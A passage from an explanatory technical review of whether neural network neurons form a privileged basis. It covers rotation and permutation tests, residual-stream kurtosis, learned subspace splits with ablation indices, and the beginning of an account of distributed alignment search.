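As in the earlier example of word embeddings, the weights that follow a representation can cancel a rotation of it. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) illustrate this with two linear layers and a rotation O of the hidden representation W₁x:

W₂O⁻¹ · OW₁x = W₂W₁x.

The network computes the same function with entirely different neurons, so nothing about the function depends on what any one neuron responds to.

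Most layers also apply an *activation function* to each neuron separately. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The order of the two operations matters, so the next layer can't generally cancel a rotation that comes before the ReLU. It can still cancel a reordering of the neurons or a rescaling by positive numbers. A layer has a *privileged basis* when something in its design or training makes certain axes, usually the neurons' own, different from other directions.

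Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that two networks must share neurons if their representations match up to a linear map and a constant shift, both at one layer and at the next. Every neuron that the task uses in the earlier layer of one network then has its own counterpart in the other, up to rescaling. A ReLU neuron counts as used if its input crosses zero on the task's data and the next layer reads its output. The proof relies on the kink that ReLU makes at zero, which an invertible linear map can move but not remove. At least m/d of the neurons must match, where d is the layer's width and m is the smallest number of used neurons with which such a network can solve the task. The guarantee is therefore weak when the layer is much wider than the task requires. It also doesn't imply that the matching neurons respond to anything a person could name.

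### Axes in the residual stream

A transformer's residual stream has no activation function, and every layer reads from it and writes to it through matrices that can be adjusted to compensate for any rotation. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain that a large feature should therefore spread over all d coordinates, contributing about 1/√d of its size to each, or about 3 percent in the model they studied, which has 1,280 coordinates. But Tim Dettmers had found coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times larger than in any other, and Elhage and colleagues found something similar in their 200-million-parameter model, where 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer reached magnitudes above 6.

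As a more general test for special axes, they computed the *kurtosis* of the coordinates, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a bell curve. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of each activation vector should look like draws from a bell curve. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers rotated the same activations at random. A kurtosis far from 3 is evidence of special axes, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule them out, because features whose strengths follow bell curves would give 3 even if they lay along the axes.

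Elhage and colleagues then ruled out two explanations. Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before a layer reads it, treats the coordinates slightly differently from other directions, but the tails were just as heavy with a version that doesn't. Rounding errors in computer arithmetic could also favour the axes. To test this, they trained models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. These models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis in their streams was about 3, so transformers evidently don't need the special axes that ordinary training produces in the stream. When all layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their own computations.

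That left the optimiser as the most likely cause. Adam, the usual choice for language models, scales the update to each weight by that weight's own gradient history, so its steps depend on the coordinate system. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates weights in proportion to the gradient, so its steps don't. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with each optimiser. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD plus momentum. The SGD model reached the same loss, though it needed about 16 times as many steps, so worse performance doesn't explain the difference. This is good evidence that Adam is the cause, at least at that size. In a mathematical analysis of a simpler model, *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026)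 finds that Muon and Shampoo behave like gradient descent in this respect, and RMSProp behaves like Adam.

We can't tell from heavy tails in a few coordinates whether the others carry anything in particular. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, using 12 language models and leaving out tokens with extreme activations. For every coordinate in one model, they found the most correlated coordinate in another model on some sentences, then measured the pair's correlation on different sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. This gap is small, but the models' own axes did better in all 12 comparisons. An optimised rotation did much better than the models' own axes every time. They found the same pattern when they matched coordinates to linguistic properties.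 A random rotation lowered the correlation by 0.018 for syntax and by 0.054 for ratings of how strongly people perceive a word's referent through each sense. Between separately trained models of the same size, the gap between the models' own axes and randomly rotated ones grew during training from about 0.003 to 0.014.

These axes are therefore not quite arbitrary, but there is little reason to expect whole parts to occupy their own coordinates in the stream. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) found that the choice of axes is even less constrained in 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2. In 25 training runs, Oskin inserted one of 13 fixed rotations partway through the stream, and the models reached the same quality. Two ordinary models trained from different seeds also held their intermediate content in frames that were no closer than unrelated ones, even after Oskin aligned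 the directions from which they produce their output. Any concatenated structure found in a residual stream would reflect how training went more than anything the architecture requires.

### The rotation comparison

If neurons are special, they should be easier to interpret than random directions in the same layer. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Network Dissection* on AlexNet, an image network that they had trained to recognise scenes. They used a collection of images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, such as colours, materials and objects, most of them marked pixel by pixel. A neuron in the layer they studied produces a map with one value for each region of the image. The procedure has five steps:

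1. Find the value that a neuron exceeds at only 0.5 percent of locations across all the images, and mark the regions above it.
2. For each concept, divide the area where the marked regions and the concept overlap by the total area that either covers.
3. If the best score exceeds 0.04, count the neuron as a detector for that concept.
4. Count the different concepts that have at least one detector.
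5. Multiply the layer's activations by a random rotation, so that each new "neuron" is a weighted sum of all the old ones, and repeat.

The layer had 256 neurons, and the rotation reduced the number of detected concepts by 80 percent. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. In a longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the count fell in both.

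The rotation removes no information, since the following layer can cancel it. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this by retraining the layers above the rotated one. Accuracy was 51.7 percent, compared with 51.9 percent when they retrained without a rotation, so interpretable neurons are not necessary for good performance.

If the count had stayed the same, the neurons would have been no easier to interpret than random directions, but the concepts could still have had directions that matched neither the neurons nor the random rotation. A positive result is also limited, because the method keeps only the best label for each neuron, so a neuron that responds to both lamps and dogs can count as a lamp detector. The method also ignores low and negative activations and any concept missing from the image labels.

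### Undoing a rotation

Brown and colleagues asked whether a network can recover when the rotation comes before the activation function. They started with a small image classifier that was 92 percent accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They rotated the first layer's values just before its activation function, froze that layer and retrained the later layers. Then they did the same to the second layer, and so on through the network.

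Retraining did not restore the accuracy. The damage was about as bad as if the frozen layers had random weights, and it grew with depth. Retraining worked for Zhou and colleagues because they rotated the values after the activation function, so the next linear layer could cancel the rotation exactly. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, the activation function had already acted on the wrong combinations of values.

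Full recovery would have meant that the learned features work equally well in any orientation. The failure to recover fully shows that a trained layer's weights suit the axes on which its activation function acts. The rotated layer was frozen, so the result does not show that the network needed those particular features. If the layer's weights had been free to change, training could have adjusted them to cancel the rotation.

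### Whether separate training runs agree

Brown and colleagues also compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. They paired each neuron in one network with a neuron in the other, choosing the pairs that maximized total covariance. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly changed the match, which stayed far from perfect. Except in the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. Brown and colleagues conclude that training does not lead to a unique set of neurons. The match improved considerably when they copied the first network's first two blocks into the second network, froze them, and trained the rest from scratch.

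Khosla and Williams (2023), by contrast, infer in *Soft Matching Distance* that networks tend to converge on similar neurons. They also paired neurons between separately trained image networks, but then gradually rotated one of the two representations. The match worsened as the rotation grew, in both early and late layers, and even between networks with different designs or training datasets.

The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. A poor match between neurons can mean that the axes differ or that the two representations have less in common overall. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones mixes these two possibilities. Rotating a representation changes only its axes, so it is the better test of whether the axes matter. The rotation test shows that the axes agree more than chance would predict, but Brown and colleagues show that the agreement is far from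 complete. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* that axes also recur across individual brains, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. According to de Varda and colleagues, the neurons of image networks come much closer to the best possible rotation than those of language models do.

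### The Spotlight Resonance Method

Another approach needs no labelled concepts and no second network. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) measures whether activation vectors crowd around the axes. The inputs are a set of activation vectors, which Bird rescales to length one, and a list of axes to test. For each pair of axes, a unit vector s(θ), the "spotlight", turns through a full circle in the plane that they span. At each angle θ, the method computes

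f(θ) = the share of activation vectors d for which d · s(θ) ≥ 0.9.

The threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a cone that extends about 26 degrees from the spotlight. If the vectors cluster around the axes, f rises whenever the spotlight passes an axis.

Bird tested small autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it, on handwritten digits and small photographs. Bird designed activation functions that act along directions other than the neuron axes, to separate the effect of the activation function from anything special about the neurons. Bird also trained with gradient descent instead of Adam, and left out normalisation. After training, f rose and fell in step with the activation function's axes. In some planes the peaks included around 90 percent of the images, while in many others f stayed near zero. f did not oscillate this way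 before training, or when Bird tested random axes or the neurons' own axes. So in these networks, representations line up with neurons only if the activation function acts on neurons.

A flat curve is harder to interpret. Bird takes it to mean that the activations do not favour the axes, but notes that subsets of the data might still do so. The threshold can also hide alignment. If every image activated four neurons equally, giving a vector such as (½, ½, ½, ½), its cosine with each axis would be 0.5, and its cosine with a spotlight in the plane of two axes would never exceed 0.71. The curve would then be zero at every angle, even if each neuron perfectly detected one feature. A lower threshold would help, but would make the angles less precise.

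Bird also looked at separate classes of photographs and found axes that seemed to respond to sky and water, to vehicles, and perhaps to eyes. These examples came from hand-picked planes. Bird calls the labels subjective and does not claim that the whole layer works this way.

### From single features to whole parts

All of these tests concern single neurons, while concatenated structure is a claim about groups of neurons. Take two variables a and b in four neurons:

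h = (a, b, a + b, a − b).

The first two neurons each respond to only one variable, and a random rotation would almost certainly leave no neuron that does. A comparison with random rotations would therefore show that the axes are special. But changing a moves h along (1, 0, 1, 1), and changing b moves it along (0, 1, 1, −1), so both variables use the last two neurons. The two directions are perpendicular, so the split is orthogonal, but the structure is not concatenated. Deleting every neuron that responds to a would also delete most of b's contribution.

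The opposite can happen too. Suppose one part holds the variables a₁ and a₂ and the other holds b₁ and b₂:

h = (a₁ − a₂, a₁ + a₂, b₁ − b₂, b₁ + b₂)/√2.

A search for neurons selective for a single variable would find none, even though the structure is concatenated: the first part occupies the first two neurons and the second part the last two. De Varda and colleagues similarly note that a feature spread over several neurons can still be confined to those neurons. If we also rotate the two parts into each other, they no longer have their own neurons, but their subspaces are still perpendicular, as in the earlier two-neuron example.

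Counting selective neurons therefore can't show whether a representation has separate parts, or even whether those parts have their own neurons. To answer the second question, researchers have to test directly which neurons belong to which part. They can look for a split using a matrix that only reorders neurons, or measure how much of each neuron's variance comes from each task.

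## Separating two functions with a learned linear map

Saha and colleagues test whether two functions use separate neurons, and compare the results with those from rotations and general invertible maps. For a pair of functions, they learn the best split they can find of each kind, then test whether its parts serve different functions.

They studied small recurrent networks, image networks and language models. In the recurrent networks, they deleted parts of the representation and measured what the network could still do. In the image and language models, they only measured what information each part holds, which is weaker evidence of separate functions.

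### Learning a matrix from each family

Gradient descent makes many small changes to a matrix's entries, and a small change to a rotation matrix usually gives a matrix that is no longer a rotation. Saha and colleagues therefore let the optimiser adjust an unrestricted matrix A, and compute Q from A with a formula that always gives a rotation matrix.

To get a rotation, they form B = A − Aᵀ, which satisfies Bᵀ = −B, and take the matrix exponential:

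Q = exp(B) = I + B + B²/2 + B³/6 + …

The transpose of exp(B) is exp(−B), which is also its inverse, so QᵀQ = I. In two dimensions, B contains one free number θ, and exp(B) is the rotation by θ. Every rotation is the exponential of some such B. For the recurrent networks, they use the Cayley map, Q = (I − B)(I + B)⁻¹, which takes less computation but can't produce a rotation that exactly reverses some direction. Neither formula produces reflections, but they aren't needed, because flipping the sign of a coordinate doesn't change which subspace it belongs to.

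A general invertible matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation:

Q = U diag(σ₁, …, σ_D) Vᵀ.

Saha and colleagues build U and V as before and compute each stretch as σᵢ = log(1 + exp(sᵢ)), where sᵢ can be any real number. This keeps every stretch positive, so Q has an inverse. Some stretches could still be far larger than others, so for the recurrent networks they add a penalty on the condition number. For 256 neurons, this family has 65,536 free parameters, compared with 32,640 for the rotations.

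Permutations need a different approach because no small change leads from one permutation to another. The *Sinkhorn relaxation* exponentiates every entry of A to make it positive, then alternately divides each row by its sum and each column by its sum until every row and column adds up to one. The result is a blend of permutations, which gradient descent can adjust smoothly. After training, the Hungarian algorithm finds the true permutation closest to the blend. This rounding step, which the other families don't need, can make the result worse, so a low score for permutations could partly reflect a poor search.

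### Two training signals

The recurrent networks perform tasks with known correct answers. To separate tasks A and B, Saha and colleagues record hidden states from trials of each task and train Q together with two linear readouts, f_A and f_B, to minimise

L = L_task(f_A(z_A), y_A) + L_task(f_B(z_B), y_B) + λL_reg,

where y_A and y_B are the correct outputs and L_reg keeps Q within its family. This asks each block to contain enough information for its own task. It doesn't penalise z_A for also containing what task B needs, and it doesn't involve deleting anything. A split can therefore minimise this loss and still fail the removal test.

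The image and language models have no such pair of tasks, so Saha and colleagues used *minimal pairs*, which are inputs that share one property and differ in the other. They rendered each of 800 photographs in the styles of 800 artworks, producing 640,000 training images. Two renderings of the same photograph share content, and renderings of two photographs in the style of the same artwork share style. For language, they took 3,900 pairs of paraphrases, which share meaning, and had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash write a sentence with the same grammatical template but different words for each.

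The training then uses a *contrastive* loss for each block. For the content block it is the average over images xᵢ of

−log [ exp(sim(z(xᵢ), z(xᵢ⁺))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(z(xᵢ), z(xⱼ⁻))/τ) ],

where z is the content block, xᵢ⁺ is another rendering of the same photograph, the xⱼ⁻ are other images, sim measures similarity, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near matches from far ones. The loss falls when images with the same content move together and others move apart. Because the matching images differ in style, this signal also pushes style out of the content block.

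The residual block gets no labels in either case.

### The double dissociation index

To remove a part from a recurrent network, Saha and colleagues compute z = Qh at every time step, set one block of z to zero, multiply by Q⁻¹ to convert back to neuron activations, and let the network continue. They measure accuracy on 500 held-out trials of each task.

Harm to one task alone would not establish separate parts, because that task might simply be more fragile, so Saha and colleagues require a double dissociation. Let s₁ and s₂ be the drops in accuracy on the tasks that the two removals should harm, and c₁ and c₂ the collateral drops on the tasks they should spare. The *double dissociation index* is

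DDI = max(min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0).

If the intended drops are 0.40 and 0.35 and the collateral drops are 0.05 and 0.03, the index is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30. If the second intended drop were only 0.02, the index would be 0, no matter how large the first was. A zero can therefore mean that a removal impaired its intended task too little, that it impaired the other task too much, or that the dissociation held in only one direction.

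Saha and colleagues describe 1 as the value for a perfect dissociation, but the realistic maximum is lower because a network can be right by guessing. On a task with two answers, a network that has lost all relevant information is still right half the time. If its intact accuracy is 0.87, the largest drop we should expect is 0.37, so the index can't exceed 0.37. Comparing raw values between tasks with different numbers of answers is therefore misleading.

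### Anti and DM1

Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 256 neurons on a set of 11 short tasks that they call the Yang task. The state at each step is mostly a copy of the one before:

hₜ₊₁ = 0.8 hₜ + 0.2 f(W_rec hₜ + W_in uₜ + b) + noise,

where uₜ is the input and f is the activation function. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU whose output is always positive, and others used tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. Both kinds exceeded 95 percent accuracy on every task.

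The main comparison is between two tasks that require different computations. In Anti, the network sees one stimulus on a circle and must respond in the opposite direction. In DM1, it sees two stimuli and must respond in the direction of the stronger one. A response within 36 degrees of the target counts as correct, so a random direction would be correct a fifth of the time. The index should therefore reach at most about 0.8.

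The usual way to look for separate neurons is the *fractional task variance* (FTV), which compares how much a neuron's activity varies across the trials of each task:

FTV = (Var_A − Var_B) / (Var_A + Var_B).

A neuron's FTV is 1 if it varies only in task A, −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both. Saha and colleagues call a neuron specialised if its FTV is above 0.5 or below −0.5, meaning its variance in one task is more than three times its variance in the other. By this standard, 74 percent of neurons were specialised in the softplus networks and 30 percent in the tanh networks. FTV remains in use, for example in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, which compares tasks with it and silences clusters of neurons to check what they do.

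In the softplus networks, every level of the hierarchy gave a clear double dissociation. Ranking neurons by FTV and deleting those at each end gave an index of 0.59, and the best rotation gave 0.73. In the tanh networks, the same ranking gave 0.00, because deleting the neurons damaged the task it was meant to spare too much. A learned permutation reached only 0.08, but a rotation reached 0.37 and a general linear map 0.47. These networks therefore do have parts that we can remove separately, but those parts don't correspond to separate sets of neurons.

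Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, had predicted this. They measured how much each neuron varied in each period of 15 tasks, such as the period when a network has to remember a stimulus. In the tanh networks, few neurons were silent in any period, but periods with similar computations still had similar patterns of variance across neurons, much as in the other networks. They concluded that tanh networks contain the same clusters, but along directions that don't align with individual neurons. Their evidence was correlational, and the removal experiments add causal evidence.

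Driscoll and colleagues also suggest why the activation function matters. They think computations that could interfere with each other need perpendicular subspaces, and that positive activity, together with a penalty on its size, favours aligning those subspaces with the neuron axes. A small calculation supports this. If no neuron's activity can be negative, every term in the dot product of two activity patterns is zero or more, so the patterns are perpendicular only if no neuron is active in both. With tanh, positive and negative terms can cancel, so two perpendicular patterns can both use every neuron.

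### A task where rotation is not enough

*Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) introduced a harder case, in which monkeys had to choose between two kinds of noisy evidence. In the network version, the inputs are a stimulus's motion, its colour, and a context signal that determines which of the two to report. Motion and colour decisions use the same two outputs, so the functions overlap more than Anti and DM1 do.

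Saha and colleagues trained ten tanh networks on this task. No reordering and no rotation gave an index much above zero, whether each part had 2 dimensions or 50. With 15 dimensions per part, a general linear map gave 0.277 on average. Their measurements of average accuracy after each removal show where an index of this size comes from:

| Removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
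| nothing | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| motion subspace | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| colour subspace | 0.846 | 0.558 |
| residual | 0.724 | 0.720 |

With the motion subspace removed, the networks perform close to chance on motion and almost as well as before on colour. The index of 0.277 is roughly three quarters of the maximum the task allows, which is about 0.37. Removing the residual lowers performance on both functions by about 0.15, so the two subspaces don't contain everything the functions need. The residual could contain what the functions share, such as the part of the state that represents the final choice.

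Saha and colleagues also tried *targeted dimensionality reduction*, the standard method for finding task variables in this kind of network. It fits a weighted sum of the neurons to predict a variable, such as motion strength, and takes the direction of the weights as that variable's axis. The axes predicted motion and colour well (R² of 0.77 and 0.76) and were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of −0.03. But projecting out any one axis at every time step changed accuracy by less than 0.5 percent, even for the context axis, which predicted context almost perfectly.

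So the networks don't depend on any one of these axes, even though the axes carry the information. But the comparison with the learned split is uneven, because regression removed one dimension and the learned split removed 15. The index for the learned split rises gradually with the number of dimensions and levels off at 15 to 20. Both methods fit linear readouts, so the number of dimensions could explain much of the difference.

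### Why the split might have to be oblique

Work on how such networks accumulate evidence suggests why rotations fail. A network that must store a running total needs a *choice axis*, a line of states that don't change when there is no input. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* (Zhang, Feng and Min, 2025) approximates the dynamics near that line by dr/dt = Mr, where r is the state and M is a matrix with one eigenvalue of zero. The choice axis is the direction that M sends to zero, and the components of r along M's other eigenvectors decay.

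An input pulse usually points partly along the choice axis and partly along directions that decay. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* explains that the pulse's lasting effect on the choice is the dot product s · i, where i is the input and s is the *selection vector*. This vector is perpendicular to all the decaying directions, but not necessarily parallel to the choice axis. For example, if the choice axis is (1, 0) and the decaying direction is (1, 1), the selection vector is (1, −1). A pulse of (5, 3) is 2(1, 0) + 3(1, 1), and after the second term decays, the state settles at (2, 0). This is the oblique projection from the earlier example with two neurons.

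A recurrent network can carry out an oblique projection by letting some directions decay. Saha and colleagues didn't compute selection vectors for their networks, so this remains a possible explanation. A researcher who wants to delete motion and spare colour has to choose which direction to delete and which readings to preserve, and with a rotation they can't make these choices independently.

Zhang and colleagues give another reason not to infer a mechanism from regression axes. A network can ignore irrelevant evidence by changing how it represents the input in each context, or by changing the selection vector. They built networks that use each strategy, and targeted dimensionality reduction gave similar results for both. In a network that changes only its input representation, regression can still clearly detect the irrelevant evidence along directions perpendicular to the selection vector,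 where it doesn't affect the choice.

### Content and style, syntax and semantics

For the image networks, Saha and colleagues tested the learned split on 10,000 new images, made by rendering each of 100 photographs in 100 styles. Every image therefore has 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. For each image, they found the nearest neighbours using only the content block, then only the style block, and counted how many shared its content or its style.

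The content metric is the advantage of the content block at finding content matches, divided by the content block's own accuracy. The style metric is the same for style. Both are 0 if the two blocks do equally well. The selectivity ratios compare the blocks over an image's 99 nearest neighbours, and equal 1 if there is no difference. These are the results for Swin-Base, an image transformer:

| Family | Content metric (nearest neighbour) | Style metric (nearest neighbour) | Content ratio | Style ratio |
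|---|---|---|---|---|
| permutation | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| rotation | 0.14 | 0.75 | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| invertible | 0.31 | 0.86 | 5.3 | 16.1 |

No selection of neurons separated content from style, while both wider families did so to some extent, though the separation is lopsided. A content metric of 0.31 means that matching content using the style block is still 69 percent as accurate as using the content block.

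The pattern was similar in the other networks except the ResNet family, where both ratios stayed between about 1.1 and 1.3 even with an invertible map. Saha and colleagues also used pictures with the outline of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The content block grouped these by shape and the style block by texture, although the content block was also good at matching textures.

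The language results come from sentence representations averaged over all tokens. Saha and colleagues tested them on 627 new sentences. To test meaning, they mixed one paraphrase of a sentence with 70 sentences that shared its grammar, and checked which block placed the paraphrase nearest. To test syntax, they did the reverse. The scores below are the advantage of the right block, computed as for images:

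| Model | Family | Syntax | Semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | permutation | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Pythia 410M | rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Pythia 410M | invertible | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | permutation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 XL | rotation | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 XL | invertible | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Here a rotation achieves most of the separation, and for meaning in Pythia 410M the invertible map adds nothing. It is less clear whether the blocks hold syntax and semantics. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases often share words, so the semantic block may partly track vocabulary. They consider the syntactic result more striking because sentences with the same template rarely have the same token in the same position. But the same-template examples they print all contain "through", "their" and "when", so a block that tracked such function words regardless of position would also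 do well.

They also used the blocks to predict brain scans. The style block was better at predicting activity in early visual areas and the content block was better for higher ones, which fits the usual account of those areas. In the language areas, the semantic block predicted activity better than the syntactic block, but the full representation did better than either.

### What retrieval can and cannot establish

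The paper's abstract describes the image and language results as dissociations under ablation, but the experiments measure retrieval. Saha and colleagues suggest, as a natural next step, deleting the content block to see whether a network can no longer recognise objects but can still judge textures. Until someone does this, the blocks, like the regression axes in the recurrent networks, contain the information, but the network may not depend on them.

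Retrieval results also can't show that a split has to be oblique. An image's nearest neighbours depend on distances within a block, which an invertible map can change by rescaling directions. The map could leave two perpendicular subspaces in place and still improve retrieval by magnifying the directions that best distinguish one style from another. A rotation can't rescale directions, so the gap between 7.2 and 16.1 for Swin-Base might come entirely from rescaling within the blocks. Saha and colleagues take the gap to mean that content and style are only moderately separable by rotation, but a fair test would follow the rotation with an unconstrained linear map inside each block.

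The removal experiments don't have this problem, because zeroing a block has the same effect however the map has stretched it. The motion and colour result is therefore the paper's best evidence for an oblique split that rescaling within the parts can't make orthogonal.

### Controls for a flexible map

A map with tens of thousands of free parameters might produce a dissociation in any network, so Saha and colleagues compared the learned maps with random and shuffled controls. For each of the ten motion and colour networks, they drew 100 random maps with the same stretches as the learned map but random rotations. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the learned maps in this experiment. Refitting the maps after shuffling the motion and colour answers among trials gave an index of 0.010. No random or shuffled map did as well as the learned map for the same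 network. Shuffling the content and style labels for Swin-Base likewise brought the metrics close to 0 and the ratios close to 1.

These controls show that the method needs a real signal. They are weaker evidence that the split reflects how the network computes, because shuffled answers leave nothing to read out, and 15 random directions are unlikely to matter much to any task.

Task pairs that share a computation are a better test, since both tasks then have real answers that a readout can find. One pair was DM1 and a version with a delay between the stimuli, which needs everything DM1 needs plus memory. The other was DM1 and a version with a second set of stimuli to ignore. Saha and colleagues tried every setting of the number of dimensions and the limit on the condition number, and the highest index for either pair was 0.05 in the softplus networks and 0.002 in the tanh networks. We would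 expect this if tasks reuse the same machinery, as Driscoll and colleagues found they do.

The equivalent test for images used handwritten digits in 100 styles. Saha and colleagues trained one split to separate content from style and another to separate content from the digit's category. The second separation should be impossible, because anything that identifies the exact image also identifies the digit. The score was 0.57 for style and −0.08 for category. The negative score means that the content block was better at finding the right digit than the block trained to find it. So the training procedure can fail when separation should be impossible, even if the labels are meaningful.

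### Tuning and abnormal states

Training sometimes made a split worse for the recurrent networks, so Saha and colleagues checked the split every 100 epochs and kept the version with the largest intended drops in accuracy. They therefore selected splits by a quantity closely related to the index. They say this selection guarantees that a more flexible family never does worse than the simpler one it started from. The guarantee applies only to the quantity they used for selection, and in the softplus networks the linear map scored 0.70 and the rotation 0.73, although every rotation is also a linear map. The search evidently doesn't always find the best split in a family, and differences of a few hundredths between families mean little.

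The linear maps' figures of 0.70 and 0.47 are also the best over all the settings tried. An accuracy measured on 500 trials has a sampling error of about 0.02, so picking the best setting could inflate the index somewhat, but it can't account for 0.47. It also can't explain the contrast with the task pairs that share a computation, because the setting for those pairs was chosen the same way.

More seriously, deletion can put a network into a state it never reaches by itself. The network may then fail because the state is abnormal, not because it lacks the information that was in the subspace. The error also carries over to later states, since each state depends on the one before. In softplus networks, neuron activations are always positive, so zero isn't a typical value. General disruption is an unlikely explanation because the other task is spared, but deletion could still disrupt the dynamics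 in only one context.

Oblique splits make this worse because deleting one part can lengthen a vector, which cannot happen with an orthogonal split. Suppose the two parts lie along (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), which are less than six degrees apart. The state (0, 0.1) is −1 times the first direction plus 1 times the second. Deleting the first part leaves (1, 0.1), which is about ten times as long as the original state. The possible lengthening grows with the condition number of Q, and some of the maps for Swin-Base had condition numbers around 10,000. Saha and colleagues never used those maps for deletion, and they also found good separation at much lower condition numbers. In the motion and colour networks, the random maps had the same condition numbers as the learned ones but caused no selective damage, which is somewhat reassuring. A more direct remedy is to replace a part with its value from another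 input instead of with zero.

### Whether an oblique split is a weaker finding

An oblique split asserts less than an orthogonal one, but how much less depends on the choice of inner product. For any invertible Q, we can define

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀQᵀQv,

which is the ordinary dot product of Qu and Qv. Under this inner product, the parts that Q separates are perpendicular. In the earlier example with directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), Q turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every oblique split is therefore orthogonal under some inner product, and the claim that a split is orthogonal only has content if the inner product comes from somewhere other than the split.

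Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, call two concepts *causally separable* if each can vary freely without the other, as a word's language can vary without its gender. They propose a *causal inner product* for language models, under which the directions of causally separable concepts are perpendicular. They estimate it from Σ, the covariance matrix of the vectors that the model assigns to tokens at its output. For two changes u and v to the final hidden representation, the product is uᵀΣv. This is the covariance, across the vocabulary, between the changes in token scores that u and v cause, so u and v are perpendicular if their effects on the scores are uncorrelated.

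This inner product, unlike the ordinary dot product, does not change under the change of output coordinates that *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* describes. A researcher could therefore rescale the final representations according to Σ and then test whether a rotation separates syntax from semantics. Saha and colleagues use ordinary angles, so their comparison of rotations with invertible maps in language models depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

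Right angles under the causal inner product aren't informative on their own. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) examines later work that used the same rescaling to study categories and hierarchies of concepts. Golechha and colleagues argue that the orthogonality results in that work are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces, and they found the same geometry when they replaced the trained token vectors with random ones. Yao and colleagues see the dispute as being about which inner product the orthogonality claim relies on. Anyone who reports right angles under the causal inner product would still need to compare them with those in an untrained model.

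Ordinary angles are better justified in the recurrent networks. The activation function rules out arbitrary changes of coordinates, and training adds independent noise of the same size to every neuron. Ordinary distance therefore measures how easily noise can turn one state into another. The failure of rotations to separate motion from colour thus reflects how these networks arrange the two functions.

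Yao and colleagues measure the strength of a claim by the largest group of transformations under which it stays true. By that standard, the claim that two functions occupy complementary subspaces is stronger than the claim that those subspaces are perpendicular, because it stays true under any invertible change of coordinates. The result of a deletion also stays the same under such a change, provided that Q changes with the coordinates. But the result changes if the origin shifts, because setting a part to zero then means something different.

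## Finding a subspace by swapping its contents between inputs

An *interchange intervention* replaces part of a network's hidden representation with the value that part has on another input. Researchers run the network on a *base* input and a *source* input, copy the part from the source run into the base run, and let the base run continue. If the part holds the variable they think it holds, the output should change as though only that variable had changed. Deleting the part, by contrast, requires choosing a zero point and can leave the network in a state that no input produces. The choice of zero point doesn't affect an interchange intervention, because shifting the origin moves both representations by the same amount.

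*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) turned this test into a search method called *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns which directions to swap. Earlier interchange interventions swapped whole groups of neurons, so they could find only concatenated structure.

### The procedure

DAS starts from a hypothesis about the variables a network computes on the way to its answer. In one of Geiger and colleagues' tasks, the network sees four objects w, x, y, z and answers "true" if both pairs match (w = x and y = z) or neither does. A natural hypothesis is that it first computes two true-or-false variables, "w equals x" and "y equals z", and then compares them. To find a subspace for "w equals x":

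1. Write the hypothesis as a small program.
2. Choose a base, such as (A, A, B, C), and a source, such as (D, E, F, F). The program answers "false" for the base, because only its first pair matches. With "w equals x" set to its value in the source, which is false, the program answers "true".
3. Run the network on both inputs and record the hidden representations h_b and h_s at a chosen layer.
4. Rotate both, and replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source.
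5. Rotate back and run the remaining layers.
6. Compare the network's output with the program's answer from step 2, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the difference.

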